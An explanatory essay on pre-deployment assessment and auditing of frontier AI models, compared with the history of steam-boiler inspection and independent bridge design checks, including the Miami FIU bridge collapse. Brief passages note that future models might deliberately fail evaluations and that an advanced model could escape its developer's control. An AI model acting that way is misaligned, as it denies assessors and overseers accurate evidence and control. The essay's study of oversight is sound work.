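# Pre-deployment AI assessments and audits, and the engineering practices cited to justify them

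## What AI assessments and audits are, and why engineering is cited for them

A pre-deployment AI assessment is an examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before its developer releases it. The assessors measure what the system can do, look for ways it could cause harm, and test the developer's safeguards. In an AI audit, the auditor also examines the developer's records, procedures and staff, and reaches a judgement that people outside the company can rely on. Most current proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. A few developers already let outsiders test such models before release, under private agreements. Many researchers want these checks to become a fixed step in development, and they support this by pointing to engineering, where inspectors examine boilers, bridges and aircraft before the public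 uses them.

### The basic terms

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, distinguishes first, second and third parties. For an electric kettle, the manufacturer is the first party. A shop that buys ten thousand kettles is a second party, because it has a customer's interest in the product. A testing laboratory that neither makes nor buys kettles is a third party. An outside consultant whom the manufacturer hires and controls still counts as a first party, and regulators who protect consumers count as second parties because they represent the users. Writers on AI use the terms more loosely, and usually call a government testing institute a third party along with private assessors.

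*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. The equivalent for a kettle would be a laboratory measuring how hot the handle gets. Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim is true. For example, a laboratory could verify that a kettle switches itself off when it runs dry, as claimed on the box, by turning it on empty and watching what happens. Assessment is the general word for work that evaluates, verifies or does both.

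To audit the kettle company, a qualified person visits its factory, compares the production records with the design that the laboratory tested, reads the complaints file and interviews the staff. The purpose is assurance, meaning justified confidence that the company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard. ISO/IEC require that the standard exist before the audit begins, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect. Audits differ in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can rely on a given audit.

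Certification is a "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", in the ISO/IEC wording that IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) repeats. For the kettle, this means a certificate that the model meets a named safety standard, and often a mark on the base. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American laboratory, goes on 22 billion products a year. In accreditation, an accreditation body examines the laboratory itself and formally recognises it as competent and impartial.

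ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory whose fees all come from one kettle company may be legally independent but still find it hard to be impartial. ISO/IEC further distinguish verification, which confirms claims about things that have already happened, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The second distinction matters particularly for AI because release decisions depend on claims about future use. An assessor can verify a developer's statement that its model refused nearly all dangerous requests in a test, but can confirm only the plausibility of a claim that the model will be safe once millions of people use it.

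### Where a check can sit in the life of a model

A developer first trains a model on large amounts of data, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output). Further training, called fine-tuning, shapes its behaviour. Staff may then use the model inside the company while others test it, and the developer keeps updating it after release. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out checks for most of these stages and the decisions each check could inform. The table follows that scheme and gives internal use its own row.

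| Stage | What an assessor can examine | Decision that the findings can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier or similar models, to see how dangerous abilities grow with size | Whether to start the training run, and with what precautions |
| During training | The unfinished model, at checkpoints fixed in advance | Whether to continue, pause or adjust the training |
| Internal use | The model as staff use it, its permissions, and the protection of its weights against theft | Whether staff may use it, and under what security |
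| Before release | The finished model, with and without its safeguards | Whether to release it, to whom and in what form |
| After release | The updated model, its new tools, and newly found ways around its safeguards | Whether to strengthen safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model |

The UK government singled out pre-deployment assessment because it can inform irreversible decisions, most clearly the decision to publish a model's weights. Once other people hold copies, the developer cannot recall them, and users may be able to remove the safeguards. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can still restrict it later, which limits the harm from a mistake.

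Release is nevertheless a late point to look for some dangers. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that risk emerges during development, because an advanced model could be stolen or escape its developer's control before any customer sees it. Brundage and colleagues add that companies may keep some dangerous systems for internal use only. A pre-deployment check tied to public launch would never reach those systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also proposes new tests after launch, when a developer adds tools such as web search or when outsiders discover new ways to draw abilities out of a model.

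Time limits what assessors can learn before release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the Institute published before taking its present name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting. Manual testing by specialists takes another one to two weeks, and a full examination by expert attackers, sometimes with trials on human users, can take several weeks. The Institute moves up a tier only when the quicker tests find something worrying, and it says that how reliably those tests identify systems needing closer examination is an open scientific question. A developer in a hurry therefore gets a less thorough assessment and might not know it.

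### The case for outside checks before release

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for having third parties verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices, with deep access to non-public information. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI models or certify products, such as METR and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the practice they recommend. The AI Security Institute also has a stake because it tests AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, gives their view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

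All of them hold that outsiders catch what insiders miss. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. An outside team does not share the history that produced the team's assumptions. The Forum says that outsiders who re-run a developer's tests may find errors in the original test code, scoring methods with a hidden bias, or results that shift when the wording of a prompt changes slightly. Outsiders can also apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards, and supply knowledge that a company lacks, for instance on biological weapons. The most direct evidence comes from tests by the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests found safety problems that developers then fixed before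 release. This is good evidence that outside testing finds problems, but it does not show how much the testers missed, or whether the companies' own staff would have found the same problems a little later. The Forum insists that outside assessment complements internal work and cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best.

Commercial pressure is another reason to use outside assessors. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release also wants to release it quickly and ahead of competitors, so safety staff may face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and the Institute likewise values outsiders for their freedom from "real or perceived conflicts". The Forum does not list avoiding such conflicts among its three functions for third parties, which are confirming the developer's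 work, testing it by other methods and adding expertise. Even an honest developer would need all three. Using outsiders does not by itself remove the conflict, because assessors depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

Audits could also help buyers, such as hospitals and banks, that want to build on a frontier model but cannot examine it in any depth. The UK government has described a large gap in information between developers and everyone else. Brundage and colleagues argue that a careful developer pays for safety work while a careless one makes similar claims at lower cost. Customers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to reward the careful one, a problem economists call adverse selection. A credible audit would make the difference visible, and one audit could serve many buyers and insurers. Brundage and colleagues claim that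 audited companies will gain an advantage, but they also worry that companies that pay for audits will lose ground to those that do not. Which of these happens depends on whether buyers, insurers or governments ask for audits.

Brundage and colleagues argue against making developers publish everything, because some of the evidence ought to stay confidential. Detailed accounts of a model's safeguards could help people break them, details of weapons scenarios could help people build weapons, and companies have legitimate trade secrets. Much of the rest means little to a reader without training. Brundage and colleagues instead model AI audits on financial audits, in which accountants read a company's private books and publish an opinion that investors use. The public must then trust the auditor's skill and honesty instead of the developer's.

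### The argument from engineering

These reasons would hold even if no other industry had ever tried independent checks. The appeal to engineering adds a claim about experience, namely that societies have done this before and that it worked. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Independent checkers examine complex products that can kill before people use them.
2. Such checks reduce harm and earn public trust.
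3. A frontier AI system is a complex product that can kill.
4. Therefore independent checkers should examine frontier AI systems before people use them.

Brundage and colleagues make the same comparison, observing that cars, aircraft and food supply chains often face more rigorous independent scrutiny than AI does. They add that they do not regard other industries as gold standards.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the evidence for that step is harder to interpret than it seems. Commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record, but Brundage and colleagues attribute it to many overlapping measures, including design approval, flight tests, compulsory accident reports, government research and criminal liability. The overall record is therefore not enough to determine how much the check before use contributed. Evidence on the separate question of whether checks also earn trust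 comes more from surveys and experiments than from accident statistics.

Step 3 also needs care because a general-purpose model, unlike a kettle, has no single known use, so an assessor must first decide which of many possible harms to look for. Proponents have in mind a model that helps someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or one that acts in harmful ways its developer never intended.

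Specialists disagree about how much of this engineering practice carries over to AI. Kierans and colleagues, who draw on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, describe three camps. Some writers think the controls used in safety-critical industries need only minor adjustment for AI. Others have tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine-learning projects and found that they expose hazards but remain workable only with continuous monitoring after release. A third group, which includes Kierans and colleagues, would borrow from several industries and match each tool to the kind of harm it handles best.

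Many of the regimes that proponents cite followed disasters, and Brundage and colleagues hope that AI can adopt similar checks before a disaster happens. Their leading example is drug approval in the United States. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and that the law did not require a safety test. The company sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. A later medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), counts 105 deaths. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could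 seize the stock only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

A bill to reform the drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to the FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, the public outcry got it passed. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. From then on, a manufacturer had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The manufacturer still produced the evidence, but the FDA could now refuse the drug. Ballentine, writing in the FDA's own magazine, credits the new system with sparing the United States a thalidomide disaster like those in Germany and England some 25 years later.

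Drug approval suits the argument well because it satisfied five conditions on which any check before use depends:

- The checker knows how the product can fail. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have exposed the danger.
- There is an agreed standard. The 1938 law required that a drug be safe when patients follow the directions.
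- The product stays the same after the check, as a drug does while its maker keeps to the formula.
- The checker is competent and independent of the maker.
- Someone has the power to refuse.

Frontier AI does not fully meet any of these conditions. The AI Security Institute concedes that assessors cannot yet measure the full range of a model's abilities. Users can bring out new abilities with better prompts, further training or added software, and future models might fail a test on purpose. The UK government noted that developers often discover what a model can and cannot do only after millions of people have used it. For such reasons, the Institute judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe, but it considered evaluations a critical incentive for developers to improve safety.

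Standards are at an early stage. The Forum wrote in August 2025 that there were no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare. An auditor can instead hold a company to its own published claims, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this has little value if the company claims only that it thought about safety. They also compared company policies, the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All fully cover information security, but only the European code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, and none fully covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

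Product certification requires that the product stay the same, and this is perhaps where AI differs most from engineering. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when the system changes, and combining periodic audits with automated monitoring. This differs from certifying a product such as a kettle, so experience with product certification is only a partial guide to how well it would work.

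Competent checkers are scarce, and most of them see only what an ordinary user sees. Governments could do the checking themselves, and the Institute argues that state bodies have unique expertise on threats to national security. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because, they argue, most governments struggle to recruit specialists and no single institution should control the oversight of AI. Either arrangement can fail if the checker comes to rely on the company. American regulators, for example, left much of the certification of the 737 MAX airliner to Boeing, and two of the planes later crashed.

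Proponents disagree about whether auditors need the power to block a release. Brundage and colleagues expect pressure to come from insurers, investors and government purchasers, who can turn away a developer with a poor audit or none. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for serious consideration of approval regulation, in which a developer would need an agency's permission, much as a drug company does. But it names several preconditions that governments should pursue before applying such regulation to frontier models. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described a system in which developers took part voluntarily and had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on confidential information. An assessor in that system can advise against a release, but the developer makes the decision.

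## Steam boilers: inspection by insurers and a common code

Some people hope that insurers will press AI developers to accept audits, and steam boilers are the closest engineering parallel. In the nineteenth century, private insurers inspected factory boilers in Britain and the United States long before most governments did. The US federal government began inspecting steamboats earlier, first under a weak law and then under a stronger one, so the two laws can be compared. Engineers later wrote a detailed code for boilers, and almost every American state has since made parts of it law.

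### Why boilers burst

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. The steam pushes on the walls, and if they give way, the hot water and steam expand violently. *Steam*, an engineering handbook, repeats Professor Thurston's estimate that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 pounds per square inch held enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles high.

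Rust thinned the plates, and some makers used poor iron or riveted it badly. When the water ran low, the exposed iron overheated and weakened. On early steamboats the main shaft drove the water pump, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. Careless operators made things worse. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes workers who put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

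An owner could see little of this from outside. Plates often rusted from the inside, and cracks formed at lap seams, where overlapping plates are riveted together. According to Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, these cracks grow over many years and hammer tests miss them. Neighbours knew even less. In 1870 a witness told a British parliamentary committee that boilers lay under pavements and in hotel kitchens, and that anyone could install one almost anywhere.

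### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the common belief that water inside an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, which made the condition of the metal worth inspecting. Few people on the rivers read the report, since the Institute printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report that had a print run of 10,000.

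Congress passed the first federal safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law did not define a sound boiler. Owners paid inspectors $5 per visit, their only income from the work. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as "often perfunctory when not fraudulent", and add that looking at a boiler without a pressure test was essentially useless.

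The 1852 law created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service and had the government pay for inspections, a change western boat owners had asked for. Inspectors gave each passenger boat's boilers a hydrostatic test once a year, filling them with water and pumping the pressure up to one and a half times the working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The law also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case, and let inspectors license engineers and order changes at any time. In return, owners persuaded Congress to drop an 1838 rule that treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence.

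John G. Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), a well-known history of these laws, describes an unregulated system that failed until the government stepped in. Langlois and colleagues tested that account with yearly estimates of explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. The rate was already falling well before any federal law. They then estimated each law's effect on the rate, controlling for the trend over time, the fleet's age and crowding on the boats. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, the rate was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors would predict.

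They also projected the earlier trend forward. For 1853 the projected rate was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles and the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, while the actual rate was still 0.0022. So the law seems to have brought forward much of an improvement that was already under way. Even this may overstate the law's effect, because glass water gauges, stronger boiler heads and pumps that ran while a boat was docked all came into wide use just before 1852, and the study has only eight years of data after the law. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research on boilers may have done more for safety than government enforcement.

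Comparing the two laws is still useful for thinking about audits. Under the first, inspectors depended on fees from the owners and had no standard to apply, and the second law changed both. Because Congress made the two changes together, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Even the better law depended on honest information from suppliers. It required makers to stamp each iron plate with their name and the type of iron, but set no penalty for false stamps. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, explains that Congress added a fine of $2,000 and two years' imprisonment in 1872, and that inspectors received machines in 1877 to run their own tests on the plates. Meier, who spoke for American boiler makers, credited inspection with cutting deaths from one per 138,700 passengers in 1858–60 to one per 2.3 million in the decade to 1888.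 But the inspection service already existed in 1858, so the figures cannot show the effect of creating it. They also include deaths from accidents unrelated to boilers.

### The insurer as inspector

In 1865, more than a decade after the stronger law took effect, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and more than 1,800 people died. Design World attributes the disaster to low water and an overloaded boat. The following year, businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Some of them had been discussing boiler explosions in a local science club since 1857. According to the history published by the company, now called HSB, they reasoned that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality.

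The guarantee came from the company's own exposure to loss. The company paid if an insured boiler burst, so any fault its inspectors missed could cost it money. An inspector examined each boiler before the company agreed to cover it, and the owner had to repair any faults he found or go without insurance. The company could charge more for a riskier boiler, and its inspectors came back while the policy ran.

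Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's figures for February 1869. Its inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They condemned four boilers as beyond repair. One inspector tapped a rusted plate with a hammer and broke a hole through it. The company pointed out that many such cases were in places with compulsory annual inspection, because state and city laws required only the hydrostatic test, which did not reveal rust or scale.

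British experience shows why it mattered that the inspector also bore the loss from an explosion. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn helped found an association in Manchester that inspected members' boilers for an annual fee but paid nothing if one exploded. Its committee thought insurance would make owners careless. Steam users disagreed, and rival companies that combined inspection with insurance took so much of its business that in 1864 the association began to offer its own guarantee. The committee's worry had some basis, though. Some owners took out policies for a nominal £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and Bartrip found that the insurer, with so little at stake, sometimes did not inspect.

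Insurers also had little power to stop the use of dangerous boilers. The chairman of one British company told the 1870 committee that it could only refuse to renew a policy. He knew of rejected boilers that stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Owners disliked shutting down a boiler for an internal examination, and an insurer that insisted might lose the customer. Inspection was voluntary, and one insurer estimated that of at least 100,000 boilers in Britain, fewer than 20,000 were under inspection in 1870. The firms that paid for it were probably those that already looked after their boilers. The committee nevertheless rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. The committee's chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association.

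Inspection could also fail when everyone did their job. *American Machinist* reported the explosion of a boiler that was well made, well kept and working at its usual pressure of 90 pounds. The explosion killed the fireman and a Hartford inspector who had entered the room a few minutes earlier.

### A written code and a common stamp

Several states had inspection laws by the 1860s, but according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Engineering History*, no state had a legal code for boilers before 1905. Meier's association of boiler makers campaigned for state inspection laws in the 1890s and failed each time, because legislators thought such laws would burden farmers and others who used portable boilers.

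In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to the New England Historical Society, the factory had switched off its newer boiler for maintenance and gone back to using the old one. Massachusetts then set up a Board of Boiler Rules, whose first rules filled three pages. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) says that ASME helped overcome manufacturers' complaints about "needless government interference" before the state passed its boiler law in 1907. ASME began work on its own code in 1911 and published the 114-page first edition in 1915.

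The code gave inspectors something definite to check against. It set rules for materials, wall thickness and test pressure, and much of it rested on calculations that any inspector could repeat. The simplest gives the stress in the wall of a thin cylinder. Imagine cutting a boiler in half lengthwise. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter for each inch of length, and the two cut walls must hold against it. Therefore:

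stress = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

Langlois and colleagues describe a typical steamboat boiler as 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At the 1852 limit of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. If the iron tears at 50,000 pounds per square inch, the safety factor (strength divided by stress) is about 5.4. Riveted seams are weaker than solid plate, and if the seam has 60 per cent of the plate's strength, the factor drops to about 3.2.

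The same calculation shows why the Hartford company distrusted the hydrostatic test. If rust removes half the thickness of the plate, the stress at working pressure doubles to 18,480 and the safety factor falls to 2.7. The annual test, at 165 pounds per square inch, would raise the stress to 27,720, still far below the plate's strength of 50,000, so the boiler would pass. A boiler also keeps rusting after it passes, so a single check before first use was not enough.

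According to Farm Collector, this formula does not work for boilers with a large internal flue, and experts disagreed about how to calculate bursting pressure. With a common code, makers and inspectors did not have to settle such disputes for each boiler.

ASME had no power to enforce the code, so states adopted it by law, at first alongside their own rules. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official who had seen a boiler bearing 22 different stamps. In December 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to set one qualification for inspectors in every state.

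Under the system that grew from this, ASME accredits the maker. An authorised inspector, who works for an insurer or a state rather than the maker, must follow the construction and witness the pressure test before the maker may stamp the boiler. The maker pays for this inspection, much as steamboat owners did in 1838, but the inspector now applies a written code and can lose their qualification. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code.

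### How much of the improvement came from inspection

Deaths from boiler explosions fell greatly, but the counts below come from different countries and are not adjusted for the number of boilers in use. Bartrip gives the British figures for boilers on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gives the American count for 1880, from the Hartford company's records. The last row, from National Board data in ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*, also includes other pressure vessels.

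| Place and period | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1840s | 104 | 209 |
| Britain, 1850s | 248 | 486 |
| Britain, 1860s | 483 | 710 |
| United States, 1880 | 170 | 259 |
| North America, 1992–2001 | not given | 127 |

In Britain, deaths from boiler explosions rose for decades and then fell from about 1870, even though the number of boilers kept growing. Compulsory inspection cannot explain the fall because Britain did not have it, and the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 only required inquiries after explosions. Bartrip lists likely causes, including mild steel, which replaced wrought iron from 1865, drilled rivet holes, machine riveting, better-trained staff and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries. Private inspection probably helped too, but it reached only a minority of boilers.

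The American evidence has the same weakness. Meier counted 157 explosions in cities and towns from 1886 to 1896, against 1,985 in country districts, although the towns had far more steam power. He cited the gap to show that the people who most needed inspection opposed it most. The gap does not show that inspection made town boilers safer, because the figures do not separate inspected boilers from uninspected ones. Towns also had the large factories, which could probably afford better equipment and engineers than country farms and sawmills.

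The code alone does not explain the later fall in deaths, from 259 in the United States in 1880 to about 13 a year across North America in the 1990s. Steel and methods of joining it improved over the same period, and factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, which took many boilers out of workplaces. Modern accident reports do not separate these causes either. The National Board found human error in 86 per cent of the 2,219 incidents it recorded for 2001, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002), but it counts faulty design and fabrication as human error along with careless operation.

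## Bridges: a second engineer checks the design

An inspector could check many boilers with one short formula, because makers built them to a few common patterns. Large bridges are often one of a kind, and designers need long calculations and computer models to work out whether one will stand. A site inspector can confirm that the builder followed the drawings, but will not notice errors in the drawings. Engineers therefore use an independent design check before construction starts, in which a second team recalculates the forces from the drawings with its own models and compares its results with the designer's.

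### The failures of 1970 and the British rules

In 1970 two steel box-girder bridges collapsed during construction, one at Milford Haven in Wales and the other, the West Gate Bridge, in Melbourne. Bridges at Koblenz in Germany and over the Danube in Austria also failed during construction at about the same time. A box girder is a hollow beam of thin steel plates, which can buckle under loads that exist only during construction. Britain then held an inquiry under Alec Merrison, after which the Ministry of Transport changed how it approved bridges.

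National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), a standard from the company that runs England's motorways and main roads, lists three changes. The ministry would still examine a designer's criteria and methods, but no longer the calculations. Designers had to supply a certificate that someone independent had checked the design and calculations. For all but minor structures, the ministry also had to approve in principle the type of bridge, materials and methods of analysis.

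The standard sorts structures into four categories. The table follows the edition of February 2025, which National Highways has since replaced.

| Category | Typical structures | Who may do the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard designs, such as a single span under 5 metres | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Larger standard designs, such as a single span of 5 to 20 metres | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
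| 2 | Everything that does not fit another category | A separate team, which may work for the same organisation |
| 3 | Complex structures, including unconventional designs, spans over 50 metres and post-tensioned concrete | A team from a separate organisation |

The designer proposes the category. A technical approval authority acting for the road's owner weighs the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and its lifetime cost, then accepts or changes the category. The designer also proposes the checker, and for category 3 the authority must agree that the checker has the right experience.

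Checkers must build their own models without seeing the designer's calculation sheets, because an engineer who reads through someone else's calculation can easily accept a mistaken assumption at the start of it. The two teams may compare results as they go. The checker also confirms that the drawings match the calculations. If designer and checker cannot settle a disagreement, they must tell the authority immediately. Construction cannot begin until the authority accepts the certificates, but the authority does not repeat the calculations, so it relies on the checker's work.

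### A new kind of bridge in Miami

Florida had a similar system when Florida International University (FIU) commissioned a footbridge over an eight-lane road in Miami that carried about 60,000 vehicles a day. The university hired a construction company, MCM, to design and build it, and MCM subcontracted the design to FIGG Bridge Engineers. On 15 March 2018 the unfinished main span fell on cars waiting at a red light. It weighed about 930 tons, according to *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019), a report by the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA. The collapse killed one bridge worker and five people in vehicles and injured ten others.

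The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* (2019). The bridge was a truss, a frame in which diagonal and vertical members join a top and a bottom. Most truss bridges are steel and have two parallel frames, but this one was concrete and had a single row of members down the middle, at irregular angles that lined up with steel pipes meant to look like the cables of a cable-stayed bridge. The NTSB found no other bridge like it. If one joint gave way, nothing else could carry the load, although FIGG believed otherwise. The span was 174 feet (53 metres) long, and its builders post-tensioned it, tightening steel inside the hardened concrete to squeeze it. Under the British rules, its length, post-tensioning and novelty would have made it a category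 3 structure.

The joint that failed was at the north end, where a diagonal (member 11) and a vertical (member 12) met the deck. The diagonal pressed on the deck at a slant. Part of its force pushed down and clamped the joint together, and part pushed sideways, towards the end of the bridge. The builders poured the deck first and let it harden before pouring the members above it, so the members could slide along the surface between the two. FIGG assumed no natural adhesion between the two pours and a friction factor of 1, which reduces the national design code's formula to:

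resistance to sliding = 0.9 × (strength of the steel bars crossing the joint + clamping force)

The resistance must be greater than the sideways push. FIGG got both sides of the comparison wrong.

Designers usually multiply a bridge's own weight by 1.25 to be cautious. But weight also adds to the clamping force that helps hold a joint, so a cautious designer would assume less weight when calculating that force. FIGG used 1.25 there too. The Federal Highway Administration, which rechecked the design after the collapse, recommends 0.9 and considered 1.0 the highest factor anyone could justify. If steel and clamping contributed equally to a joint's resistance, using 1.25 instead of 1.0 would overstate that resistance by an eighth.

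The error in the sideways push was much larger, with the true push nearly twice what FIGG had calculated. FIGG had run four computer models. The model of the finished bridge gave the largest push at both ends of the main span, but FIGG designed the joints using only the results of two other models.

Tests after the collapse showed that the concrete and steel met the specification, and investigators found no significant departure from the drawings in the steel bars they examined. The fault was in the design, and a second engineer should have found it.

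### How the reviewer missed the error

Florida's rules for unusual bridges required a peer review by a firm with no other part in the project. The reviewer had to verify the design independently, with different software. The state's manual said the review was "not simply a check" of the designer's plans and calculations.

MCM and FIGG had planned to give the job to another FIGG office, even though the university's request for proposals had asked for an independent firm. In June 2016 the Florida Department of Transportation told FIGG that it had to use an outside firm. FIGG had not included the cost of an outside review in its price, and now asked for bids. Louis Berger, an engineering firm, offered to do the review for $110,000, and two rivals bid $85,000 and $63,000. On 10 August Louis Berger warned FIGG that a lower fee might mean "less effort/value", and asked for the chance to make a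 final offer. The next day it agreed to do the work for $61,000, 45 per cent less than its first bid and $2,000 below the lowest rival bid. It also cut the time from ten weeks to seven to meet FIGG's requirements. FIGG wrote in an email that the scope of work had not changed.

The review was narrower than the rules required. Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and calculated the forces within its members. He did not analyse the joints, or the construction stages in which the bridge would be supported differently. He told investigators that he had initially suggested analysing the joints, but that the designer had not agreed to the budget and time. He gave this explanation after six people had died, and it suited his firm, but the emails about the fee and schedule are consistent with it.

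The main span failed while it stood alone on two piers, before the builders had added the rest of the bridge, and the second engineer had not modelled that stage. Leaving out the joints was probably the worse omission. FIGG's own model of the finished bridge showed the largest push at the two ends, so checking the joints might have exposed the problem without an analysis of the construction stages.

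Louis Berger nevertheless certified in February 2017 that the plans for the span complied with state and federal requirements. These included investigating the structure during construction but did not specifically call for a reviewer to check every joint, so the rules are partly to blame.

Louis Berger was also not qualified to do the review. Florida approved firms for complex concrete bridges only if they had at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience designing them. The state had rejected Louis Berger's 2013 application for lack of experience. Because of a technical error, the state's website listed the firm as approved, and Louis Berger cited the website when it told FIGG it was qualified. After the collapse, the state said the website was for information only and firms should have confirmed the approval by letter.

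State officials relied on the weak review, so they could not make up for it. Their engineers examined the plans only at a high level and did no calculations of their own, noting that an independent reviewer was verifying the design. They came close to the problem in June 2016, when they told FIGG to pay particular attention to sliding forces at the joints through all phases of tightening the steel. FIGG agreed that the sequence was important and promised to verify the stresses at each step in the final design. In November 2017 the state asked for the peer review's paperwork as a quality check, and FIGG sent it the same day.

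Louis Berger was formally independent. It had no part in the design, used different software and signed its own certificates. But FIGG, the firm under review, chose it from among competing bidders and negotiated its fee and deadline, and so largely decided how much review the design would get. Similar pressure can arise in AI, where outside testers often have only a short time with a model before release.

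The reviewer's lack of experience is another possible cause, and one collapse is not enough evidence to separate the two. By his own account, though, the engineer knew that the joints needed analysis, so lack of time and money explains why he left them out better than lack of knowledge does. Louis Berger shares the responsibility because it accepted the lower fee for the same scope and then signed the certificates.

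The British rules would have made this failure less likely, because they require the checker to examine all aspects of the design and the authority to judge the checker's experience. But the British designer proposes the checker, and an underpaid firm could sign a certificate in Britain too. Judging how well design checks work in general would also require knowing how many errors other checkers caught in time, which can't be learned from a collapse.

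### Cracks above an open road

Warning signs appeared weeks before the bridge collapsed. Engineers generally accept cracks up to about 0.016 inches wide in reinforced concrete. In the days before the collapse, the cracks at the north joint were more than 40 times that width.

The inspection firm, Bolton, Perez and Associates, first reported cracks on 13 February, while the span was still in a yard beside the road. On 24 February workers removing the temporary supports heard a loud crack and found cracking at the joints at both ends. On 10 March the contractors moved the span over the road and released the tension in steel rods inside member 11, which had needed them only for the move. The cracks then grew. On 12 March MCM sent FIGG photographs and wrote that some of the cracks were rather large and of concern.

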